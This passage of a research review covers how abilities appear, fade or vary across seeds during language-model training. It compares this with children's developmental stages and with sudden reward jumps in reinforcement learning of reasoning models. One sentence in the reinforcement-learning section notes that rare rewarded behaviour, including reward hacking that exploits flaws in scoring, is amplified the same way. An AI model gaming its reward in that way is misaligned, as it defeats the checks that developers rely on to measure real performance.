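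Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar balance into a quantitative forecast. They estimated each solution's complexity by how far software could compress its code and data. The predicted time of the switch is

N\* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1 − α))

where ΔC is the difference in complexity after a fitted adjustment, and α and γ are also fitted. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio ΔC/ΔL would quadruple the time. With three fitted numbers per setting, the theory closely predicted the outputs of transformers on regression, classification and a task of estimating token frequencies. The switch time grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, as predicted, though the last two observed switches came later than the formula implies.

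### Where the explanations disagree

In all these accounts, the network reaches the fading solution first, and a solution that takes longer to learn but has lower training loss then replaces it. The accounts differ on why the general solution comes first.

The experiment with identical images fits both main explanations. It removes the hybrid strategy's loss advantage, so an account based on loss and complexity also predicts that in-context learning will persist. The second-layer transplants distinguish between the explanations better, because loss and complexity alone do not explain why a network learns to use the context sooner when it can reuse parts of a competing strategy.

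Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that an ability can fade without competing circuits. They studied the regression task with kernel methods, which cannot form circuits during training. The specialized solution can be written as a polynomial in the prompt. Its low-degree terms depend mostly on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, and they approximate ridge regression, the general solution. The higher-degree terms depend on finer details and take more data to learn, so the general solution appears first, as a partly learned version of the specialized one.

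Another experiment tested this on 12-layer transformers, each trained on a set of 256 tasks. The sets had the same mean and covariance but differed in kurtosis, a statistic that reflects how common extreme values are. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its usual size delayed memorization, and with no excess kurtosis the model kept generalizing for the whole run. The number of tasks can't explain this difference because it was the same for every model. An account based on loss and complexity could explain it only if the loss or the complexity also changed enough between the sets.

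Findings on the effect of width also conflict. In the 2023 image-label experiments, Singh and colleagues found that wider embeddings slowed the decline, which they attribute to less competition for space. In the Markov-chain task, however, Park and colleagues needed 16 times as many chains to see the general pair-counting solution when they made the embeddings four times wider. Wurgaft and colleagues also found more memorization with wider MLP blocks. Varying the same kind of width in both tasks would show whether the task causes the difference.

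Two further experiments would help to decide. One would train models in which the strategies cannot share second-layer heads, while keeping their final losses the same. If in-context learning still rose in the same way, sharing would matter less than the transplants suggest. The other would run the regression task for much longer above Carroll and colleagues' threshold. If the model eventually specialized, that would support the Bayesian account. If it kept generalizing, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might lack the capacity to memorize so many tasks.

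The shared-circuit explanation currently has the best support in the image-label task, where the experimenters moved the relevant parts. Turnbull and Simon's account has the best support in regression, because it predicted the effect of changing the tasks but not their number. It may not extend further, because it covers only linear tasks with Gaussian inputs.

### Fading in pretrained language models

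General in-context learning does not seem to fade in ordinary pretraining. It stayed roughly constant on Olsson and colleagues' measure after induction heads formed, and Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy kept rising. Text contains many words, most of them rare, and both properties delayed fading in the image-label task. Prompts also contain new names and facts that a model cannot have memorized.

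Narrower abilities do fade. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could tell nouns from adjectives by sentence structure alone. They replaced the noun and adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random embeddings, then tried to tell the two apart with a simple classifier applied to the models' hidden states. Across checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models trained from different seeds, the classifier succeeded early in training, but its accuracy fell to chance by the end. Pythia-1.4B showed a similar loss.

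The model loses the ability to handle unfamiliar tokens, but it may still use context for familiar ones. In a small artificial version of the task, models often kept using context for known words after they had failed completely on random ones. L2 regularization did not prevent the failure there, but resetting the embeddings every 1,000 steps did, because the model could never rely on them for long.

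Some declines come from memorized text overriding the prompt. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found that Pythia 12B got worse during pretraining on eight of twelve tasks. In one task, the model must end a quote beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models increasingly favoured the familiar ending "fonder" as training went on. Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so their result doesn't show how common such declines are.

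Declines can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that a large Anthropic model's accuracy on one task changed direction several times in a single training run. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and Tay, 2022) found that performance on six of eleven inverse-scaling tasks fell as models grew, then improved again in the largest models.

In other cases, a mistake appears and then fades. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia on indirect object identification, scoring only the choice between the two names. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model was right 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. Attention heads that copy the repeated name had developed before the head that suppresses it. The model later became almost perfect at the task. Nine other training runs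 showed the same dip, with an average low of 28%.

Howe reports that Pythia-70M loses induction late in training, and performance can also collapse after long reinforcement learning. Losses after fine-tuning are a separate case because the training data has changed. *CapTrack* (2026) measured drops of up to 29% in multilingual robustness after instruction tuning. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that training on some data of the original kind greatly reduces forgetting.

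No one has tracked a wide, unselected range of skills through pretraining to count how many fade. The existing cases suggest that fading is uncommon for broad skills and more likely where a memorized answer conflicts with the prompt.

### What one checkpoint can miss

Testing a model at one checkpoint doesn't show what it could do earlier or what it will do after more training. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M appears to choose the wrong name systematically, but testing only the finished model would not reveal this. In the image-label task, in-context learning looked permanent when training stopped at 500,000 steps. Training loss would not have revealed either change.

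Longer pretraining can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning, even when the pretrained model itself keeps improving. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that OLMo-1B kept improving on standard tests up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. They did not see this decline in OLMo-7B over the same range.

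Michaelov and Bergen recommend repeating tests whenever a model receives further training. An ordinary accuracy test may miss a change in strategy, since the image-label models answered training sequences correctly under either strategy. Prompts like those in the flip test are useful because the old and new strategies produce different answers to them.

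## Whether networks, and children, learn in a fixed order

Most findings about stages come from one or a few training runs. They apply to other runs only if those runs learn the same skills, in the same order and at the same time. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Developmental psychologists have argued about similar claims for decades, and some used neural networks to test their theories.

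### Fifty runs of the same models

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine newly trained copies of each of five Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are ten seeds per size.

Models of the same size had similar average performance across random seeds. At every size, most of the improvement in accuracy came after about step 1,000 of 143,000. The way hidden states came to encode grammar and meaning also followed a similar course across model sizes.

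Individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of questions. They can therefore have the same score and still differ on more than a third of their answers. The early peak probably isn't a sign of shared knowledge. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models start out with the same wrong default answers.

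To compare timing, they divided each run into five states, using statistics of the weights. The table shows the average step of each change of state and its spread across seeds:

| Model size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
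| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

Timing was regular in the small models but not in the largest. The last row already excludes two outlier runs, whose loss spiked and whose accuracy suddenly dropped. They were also the only runs to return to an earlier state, so the order of the states has exceptions too. Both outliers were models with 410 million parameters, and it would be useful to know whether larger models vary even more.

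### Skills that only some seeds learn

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used many more seeds and tested single skills. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. Larger models succeeded more often.

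This can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly with scale. Researchers usually train one model per size, so their curve jumps if one model happens to fall in the low cluster and the next size up falls in the high cluster. Another set of seeds could give a smooth curve. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so a scoring threshold doesn't explain them.

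They also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Pretraining a large model 80 times would cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times, and each time continued training on a mixture of news and exam questions. Guessing gives 25%, and a model that doesn't answer in the required format gets 0%.

| Model size | Exam questions in the mixture | Accuracy across 80 runs |
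|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or more |

The split thus mainly reflects whether a model learned the answer format, so it provides little evidence about whether models acquire knowledge at random.

A third task shows most clearly that different runs can learn different things. Models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order. In one set of 80 six-layer models, most applied the grammatical rule to nearly every new sentence, while some never did.

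Zhao and colleagues compared models at the end of training, so a failed run might have succeeded with more training. This seems less likely for question formation, because those models trained for 600,000 steps and the failed ones had settled on a different rule.

### A stable average made of random parts

These results are compatible with PolyPythias because averages over many skills hide much of the variation. Suppose a benchmark tests 100 independent skills, and each run has a 50% chance of learning each one by a certain step. Most runs will then score between 40% and 60%, although any two will match on only about half the skills. Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models of the same five sizes learned individual skills at widely different times.

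The average order can be stable for a similar reason. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with different seeds. For each model, they ranked grammar tests by how soon it reached 90% of its final accuracy on them. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743.

We can estimate how much disorder a correlation of 0.743 allows by assuming that a run learns each skill at the skill's average time plus independent random variation, and that both are normally distributed. Chance then accounts for about a quarter of the variance. The gap below is measured in standard deviations of the skills' average times.

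| Gap between two skills' average times | Chance that a run learns them in reverse order |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 1% |

Under these assumptions, a typical early skill almost always comes before a typical late one, but the order of two neighbouring skills is only slightly more predictable than a coin toss.

### Simple statistics first

The best evidence for a shared order concerns the statistics that networks learn from their data. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited pictures from one class so that their average pixel values and the correlations between pixels matched those of another class. For example, an edited picture might still look like a bird to a person but have the simple statistics of a truck. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned more than 40% of these pictures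 to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later in training, networks relied much less on these statistics and more on finer structure. The pattern was similar across network sizes and architectures.

The language experiments used two kinds of generated text. One matched real text only in how often each token occurs, while the other also matched how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs. Pythia's loss reached its first low point on the single-token text before it did on the pair text, and both lows came within the first few hundred steps. The random seed had very little effect on the loss curves. A longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, did not consistently change their shape, which makes it less likely that the learning-rate schedule sets the order.

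Belrose and colleagues suggest why simple statistics should dominate at first. They expand the average loss as a sum of terms, in which statistics that involve k inputs at a time carry a factor of 1/k!. This factor is 1 for averages, 1/2 for correlations and only 1/120 for fifth-order statistics. They offer this argument as motivation rather than proof.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied dependencies among more than two tokens. They made synthetic copies of a text collection, each preserving only dependencies among a limited number of tokens at a time. A BERT-like model trained on the real text improved about equally on all the copies for the first 20 epochs. Its loss on the simplest copies levelled off at around epoch 60, while its loss on the most complex copy kept falling. On artificial data in which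 tokens interacted in groups of four, a three-layer network plateaued at both the best two-token and the best three-token approximations.

A shared order doesn't make the runs themselves more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each size:

| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models are learning |
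|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Hardly changes | Little; predictions stay nearly uniform |
| 16–256 | Shrinks quickly | How often each token occurs |
| 256–2,000 | Grows quickly | To use context |
| After 2,000 | Shrinks slowly in larger models | To make better use of long contexts |

The loss fell throughout, so the models were improving even while they became less alike. They probably diverged because there is only one correct set of token frequencies to learn, but many ways for a small model to start using context. By the end, models trained from different seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but differed more on rare tokens than they had before training.

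### The same text in a different order

Different seeds shuffle the training text, but the mixture stays roughly the same throughout each run. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) ran a stronger test in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*. They trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens in random order and in three sorted orders, based on the age at which people learn the words, word frequency and the variety of verbs. They then fitted a single model with five latent states to the 14-million-parameter runs.

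All four orderings led models through the same sequence of states, but the models spent different amounts of time in each. Text sorted by word frequency kept them longer in one middle state, and the other two sorted orders kept them longer in the next. This supports a fixed order with flexible timing, though only for broad phases in very small models. The states come from statistics such as the size of the weights, which may change similarly in any long run with the same learning-rate schedule.

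Accuracy on individual skills did depend on the order of the training data. Across model sizes, sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average. Sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting also changed when models saw code, scientific abstracts and web pages, so the linguistic property used for sorting may not have caused these changes in accuracy.

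Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, asked which texts move a model's weights towards their final values. In 18 Pythia and PolyPythias configurations, literary texts did so more strongly early in training, and scientific and technical texts more strongly later. This pattern held broadly across sizes, initial weights and data orders. But it doesn't establish an order of skills, because a text can move the weights towards their final values without teaching a skill that any test would detect.

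### What makes a stage in child development

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that children's thinking develops through four stages, from the sensorimotor stage of infancy to the formal reasoning of adolescence. In his theory, children reach these stages at different ages but always in the same order. Within a stage, their abilities are relatively stable and form an organized whole. At a transition, their behaviour changes discontinuously and they acquire a new kind of knowledge.

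In Piaget's theory, therefore, children go through the stages in a fixed order but not at fixed ages. Related abilities can develop far apart, which is a difficulty for the idea of an "organized whole". Children typically understand that spreading out a row of counters leaves their number unchanged years before they accept that reshaping a ball of clay leaves its weight unchanged.

Robert Siegler, an American psychologist, proposed that children's thinking develops in "overlapping waves" rather than distinct stages. A child has several strategies at once and gradually changes how often they use each one. To add 5 and 3, the same child might count from one on Monday, count up from five on Tuesday and remember the answer on Wednesday. The image-label transformers that used two strategies side by side for a long stretch of training fit Siegler's account better than Piaget's.

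Critics also asked how anyone could tell a discontinuity from a fast but continuous change, which is the problem with S-shaped loss curves too. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise cognitive development*, took their answer from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how smooth changes in conditions cause jumps in behaviour. In its cusp model, behaviour x settles in a valley of

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

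where a and b are control parameters. If b = 3, there are two valleys whenever a lies between −2 and 2. As a slowly rises, x stays in the lower-valued valley until that valley disappears at a = 2, then jumps from −1 to 2. If a falls again, x jumps back only at a = −2. If b is negative, there is only one valley and x changes smoothly.

The theory therefore predicts that, along with a spurt in performance, test scores should form two clusters and become more variable near the transition. Researchers can also test for the two different jump points, an effect called hysteresis.

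The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found match one of these signs, but that is weak evidence by itself. Suppose each learner improves smoothly over 2,000 steps, and their starting times are spread evenly over 40,000 steps. At any moment in that period, only about 5% of them are partway through, so their scores form two clusters even though no learner's ability jumps.

### A network on the balance scale

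Psychologists have tested these ideas most thoroughly on the balance scale. A child sees weights on both arms of a scale and says which side will go down. Siegler described four rules that children use:

| Rule | What the child considers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Weight only |
| 2 | Weight, and distance if the weights are equal |
| 3 | Both, but guesses when they conflict |
| 4 | Weight multiplied by distance |

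With three weights at distance 2 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right, the products are 6 and 8, so the right side goes down, but a child using Rule 1 or 2 predicts that the left side will.

In 1989, James McClelland trained a small network on such problems, with separate hidden units for weight and distance. During training, it went through periods when its answers resembled those given by the first three rules. The order came largely from the training examples, since McClelland assumed that children see more cases in which only weight matters and gave the network more of them. The uneven pace came from the network's two layers of connections, as in the mode equation for linear networks.

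Researchers disputed whether those periods were stages in Piaget's sense. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's simulations and found no evidence of stage transitions when they applied tests from catastrophe theory. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, added random variation and let the network keep learning from its own answers during the test. This version changed continuously, yet it reproduced several signs of a transition that researchers had reported in children. These signs are therefore less decisive evidence of a stage transition than they seemed, at least when taking the test can change the learner.

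### Broad categories before fine ones

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained this with two-layer linear networks, which learn strong modes first. In data with a tree-like structure, the strongest modes are the broadest distinctions.

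The table below shows how a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly. The half-times assume a starting strength of 0.001. The last column shows how much each distinction, once learned, adds to the network's estimate that a salmon can fly.

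| Distinction | Singular value | Half-time | Effect on "a salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | +0.25 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The estimate rises to about 0.38 before falling back to the correct value of zero. For a while, the network treats flying as something animals do, because it has not yet learned to tell the two animals apart. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who say that worms have bones, a belief they can't have learned from direct experience. Single-layer networks never make this kind of error.

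The order depends on the data, so broader categories are not always learned first. People learn the names of middle-level categories such as "bird" faster than those of broader or narrower ones. Saxe and colleagues point out that children make their early distinctions between categories before they learn to name them. They also show that a network learns middle-level categories faster if those categories differ sharply enough from one another.

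### Children and language models learning syntax

Evanson and colleagues compared their 48 GPT-2 models directly with children. They used published speech samples from 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years, whose grammar seemed to develop in three stages. For each stage, they found one matching test of whether a model makes the verb agree with its subject:

| Stage | What children produce | What the models must handle |
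|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences | Agreement in simple sentences |
| 2 | Questions with words such as "what" | Agreement in questions |
| 3 | Relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw" | Agreement across a relative clause |

In 46 of the 48 models, accuracy passed 55% in the same order as in children. If every order were equally likely, we would expect about 8 to match.

That figure makes the match look more impressive than it is. Three skills can be learned in only six possible orders. When Evanson and colleagues instead ranked tests by when a model reached 90% of its final accuracy, a test of agreement in simple sentences was among the last. The models also failed at stage 3 whenever a nearby noun differed in number from the subject, so they were relying on that noun and had not learned the rule. A much larger GPT-2, trained on more text, handled such cases.

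The models also did not learn in separate stages. Performance on about 95% of the tests that all models eventually passed began to improve within the first 300 training steps, including on those that took longest to learn. This fits Siegler's overlapping waves theory better than a theory in which one skill must be complete before the next begins.

Later work offers little support for a common curriculum. Elgaar and Amiri ordered training text by the age at which people learn its words, and this gave no consistent advantage on grammar tests. The ordering was a poor match for what children hear, though, because much of the text it placed early was code and other structured data.

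### What the parallels come from

Some similarities between children and networks probably come from the structure of the data. Frequent patterns and broad distinctions give any gradual learner a stronger signal, so both can learn them first without having similar mechanisms. McClelland's network learned about weight before distance because of the examples it received, and Saxe and colleagues can change the learning order by changing how the categories differ. In the syntax comparison, simple sentences are both more common and less complex than relative clauses, and Evanson and colleagues could not separate the effects of frequency and complexity. Training on text in which relative clauses are unusually common would help separate them.

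The analogy fails where development depends on more than the statistics of the input. Children's brains and bodies mature, and children choose what to look at, touch and ask about, whereas GPT-2 receives fixed text on a schedule its developers set. The tests also differ. The children had to produce a structure in ordinary speech, while the models only had to give a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen found in 2022 that word frequency has far more influence on the order in which language models learn words than on the order in which children do. A child's stages are therefore a poor guide to when a language model will acquire a skill, even where the broad order looks the same.

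## Sudden changes during reinforcement learning of reasoning models

In pretraining, a language model receives the correct token after each prediction. Reinforcement learning gives it much less information. The model writes a complete answer, a program checks the result, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which work through mathematics and coding problems at length before answering. If the model never earns a reward unaided, it can't learn this way, which is another cause of plateaus.

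### When every answer earns the same reward

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If one of 64 answers is right, its advantage is about 7.9, and the advantage of each wrong answer is about −0.13. If all 64 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

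If each answer is right with probability p, a group of G answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G:

| Success probability p | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.64% |

Even with unlimited samples, learning would start slowly. Take a model with one adjustable number θ and success probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Following the gradient of the average reward gives

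dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

For small p, this is close to dp/dt = p², the same equation that produces long waits in products of three weights. If p starts at 0.001, about nine tenths of the time it takes to reach 0.5 is spent getting to 0.01. GRPO's rescaling shortens the wait, but progress still speeds up as successes become more common. The same applies to any rewarded behaviour that a model rarely produces, including reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in the scoring.

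### The "aha moment"

The best-known report of a sudden change in this type of training comes from the company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1-Zero's answers became longer and more accurate, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider what it had written. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that reflective words became several times more frequent and that the word "wait" appeared abruptly.

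Other researchers soon found the same behaviour in models that had received no reinforcement learning. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found self-reflection in the base models used for small replications of R1-Zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested this most directly, by giving 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. The base model's answers already contained "wait", "aha" and attempts to verify the problem. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

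In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for a sudden change while training a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model was already reflecting, verifying and exploring alternatives by step 10. Words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more common over the first 1,800 steps, and the average answer grew almost linearly from 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps. They conclude that there was probably no sudden "aha moment".

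Their main run started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, which might explain the early reflection. However, runs from the base model had nearly identical curves for reward, accuracy and answer length. Zeng, Huang and colleagues reported an "aha moment" in another replication, but it came after only a few training steps, so the behaviour was probably present, at least occasionally, from the start.

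*Inherited, Not Invented* points out that some reports of new reflective behaviour don't give the rate of that behaviour in the base model. Without that rate, readers can mistake a rise from rare to common for a first appearance. The use of "wait" may well have risen steeply in R1-Zero, but the evidence is against the claim that reinforcement learning suddenly created the ability to reflect.

### Whether changes of approach help

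A model can write "wait" without changing its approach. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, therefore set three conditions for an "aha moment" on a given problem at checkpoint k:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's chance of solving the problem is below δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, its chance of changing approach partway through an answer is below δ₂.
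3. At checkpoint k, answers with such a change are right more often than all answers to the problem, by more than δ₃.

They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and had GPT-4o label changes of approach in over a million answers. Only 6.3% of answers contained one, and only 1.8% of samples met all three conditions. The results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, were:

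| Task | Answers with a change | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all three tasks, answers in which the model changed its approach were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for other answers. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because more than four fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The mathematics result is better evidence. After controlling for the problem being solved, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that answers with a change of approach were still about 8 percentage points less accurate. They also found no point in training after which changes became reliably helpful. These results don't show that changing approach causes mistakes, since a model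 may be more likely to change approach when its first attempt is going badly.

The small models also learned little, improving only from 31% to 35% accuracy in mathematics over 950 steps, so these runs were unlikely to show a large jump in reasoning.

Asking the models again with an instruction to reconsider raised their accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. However, Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an "Oops Moment", in which a model reaches the right answer and then changes it after unnecessary reflection.

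### Jumps from near-zero reward

Evidence for sudden jumps in the reward itself is much stronger. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses coding problems based on Manufactoria, a game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The problems use a programming language invented for the paper, so no model could have seen solutions written in it. In one family of problems, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

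Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it with three different rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress that levels off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs |
| Share of tests passed at first, then all-or-nothing | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

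The pattern was similar in a second family of Manufactoria problems, in a 14-billion-parameter model from a different developer, and when the 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The share of correct bouncing-ball programs jumped to about 70% near step 200. There was no preliminary stage in this task because the model could already solve a few of the problems. In the second Manufactoria family, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the task.

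Sun and colleagues call these jumps grokking, but the jumps differ from grokking in the usual sense because even the reward on the training problems was close to zero throughout the plateau.

The jumps also differ from the scoring artefacts discussed earlier because an all-or-nothing reward, unlike an all-or-nothing benchmark, affects how the model learns. A program that passes nine tests out of ten earns no more than one that passes none. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.1% would yield less than one correct program per step on average. The share of tests passed could still have been rising during the 450 flat steps, and plotting it would show whether the programs were getting closer to correct.

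Amplifying a very rare success would produce the same flat stretch and steep rise as discovering a new method, so the shape of the curve is not evidence that the model gained a wholly new ability. Even if all 12,800 attempts failed, the average success rate could have been above zero, though it was probably below about 0.02%. Sun and colleagues argue that the model discovered a new method, and the unfamiliar language makes that plausible.

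The 450-step wait may also not be typical, since the listed settings use a single seed. More seeds would show whether it is, but a run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 high-end processors.

### Ways off the plateau

Partial credit worked as a warm-up because it rewarded some failed programs more than others. It also made learning faster and steadier when the model already had a small chance of success. Sun and colleagues then tried to shorten the remaining wait before the jump. Experience replay saves correct answers and adds up to three of them to the group when the same problem comes up again. This made the jump come earlier, but the model then improved more slowly. Showing the model which tests its program had failed and letting it continue also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable.

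Easier problems could replace the warm-up if they were the right kind. After training on basic puzzles, some models practised recognizing patterns in the tape and others practised treating the tape as a binary number. The two kinds of practice were about equally hard, but only pattern recognition prepared a model for finding colour sequences, which it then mastered almost completely.

None of these methods is guaranteed to work. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

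### Gaps between easy and hard problems

Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that the gaps in difficulty between problems affect how long the plateaus last. Their simplified transformer must follow a list of L instructions, each of which changes the current state to another of d possible states. It earns a reward only if the final state is right. The model can already carry out each instruction and must learn only to attend to the correct one at each step.

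Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. For large d, the success rate is about 1/d + Δ^L, where 1/d comes from lucky guesses, and the training signal from lists of length L is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ)

If Δ is 0.5, the first factor is about 0.03 for a list of five instructions and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for a list of 35. The model therefore learns almost nothing from long lists at first, and it stops learning much from short lists once Δ is close to 1. Training plateaus when the model stops learning much from short lists before longer ones provide a useful signal.

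Attention makes this more likely when the lengths are far apart. When the model gives half its attention to the correct instruction in a list of 10, it gives about 69% to the correct one in a list of 5, so it can still learn from the shorter list. But if the next length is 500 instead of 10, the model already gives 99% of its attention to the correct instruction in the list of 5 by the time it gives half in the list of 500.

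Let R be the ratio between neighbouring lengths, and C a constant that sets how strongly the fixed skill favours the correct state. When R grows with d, each plateau lasts for a time of order d^(C−1). When R is fixed, it is at most of order

d^((1 − C/(C+R))C − 1)

after leaving out the same factors in both cases. With C = 10, the exponent is 9 for very large gaps, but at most 4 for R = 10 and 0.67 for R = 2. Once the model solves 1% of the longer lists, it reaches 99% comparatively quickly. Smaller gaps thus shorten the guaranteed maximum wait, but the theorem doesn't rule out plateaus. It also gives no specific ratio at which learning becomes abrupt.

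The analysis makes strong assumptions: only one attention layer learns, it starts with uniform attention, and problems differ only in length. Real problems can also differ in the skills they require, as the two kinds of Manufactoria practice did. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also prove that supervised training on every intermediate state avoids the initial flat stretch, so the stretch results from the lack of feedback on individual steps as well as the length of the task.

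Huang and colleagues' experiments support the predicted plateaus better than the predicted jumps. In a small transformer trained on lists of length 5 and 35, success on the longer lists stayed near zero for the whole run. With lengths of 5, 15 and 45, the model progressed from one length to the next after shorter plateaus. They also trained Qwen models to multiply numbers, using 1,000 training steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed completely when it trained only on five-digit numbers. When it trained on every length from three to nine digits, it learned the lengths in order, each soon after the one before. When it trained on only three, six and nine digits, it took much longer to start learning the next length and never learned the longest.

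That comparison is useful because both mixtures end at nine digits. In a similar experiment with a larger model, the mixture with wider gaps also contained longer numbers, up to 18 digits instead of 10, so the gaps weren't the only difference. Even the first comparison matches the theorem only loosely. Going from three to six digits is a ratio of only 2, which the theorem counts as moderate, but the experiment puts it in the mixture with large gaps. The number of digits is probably not a good measure of how many steps the model must get right.

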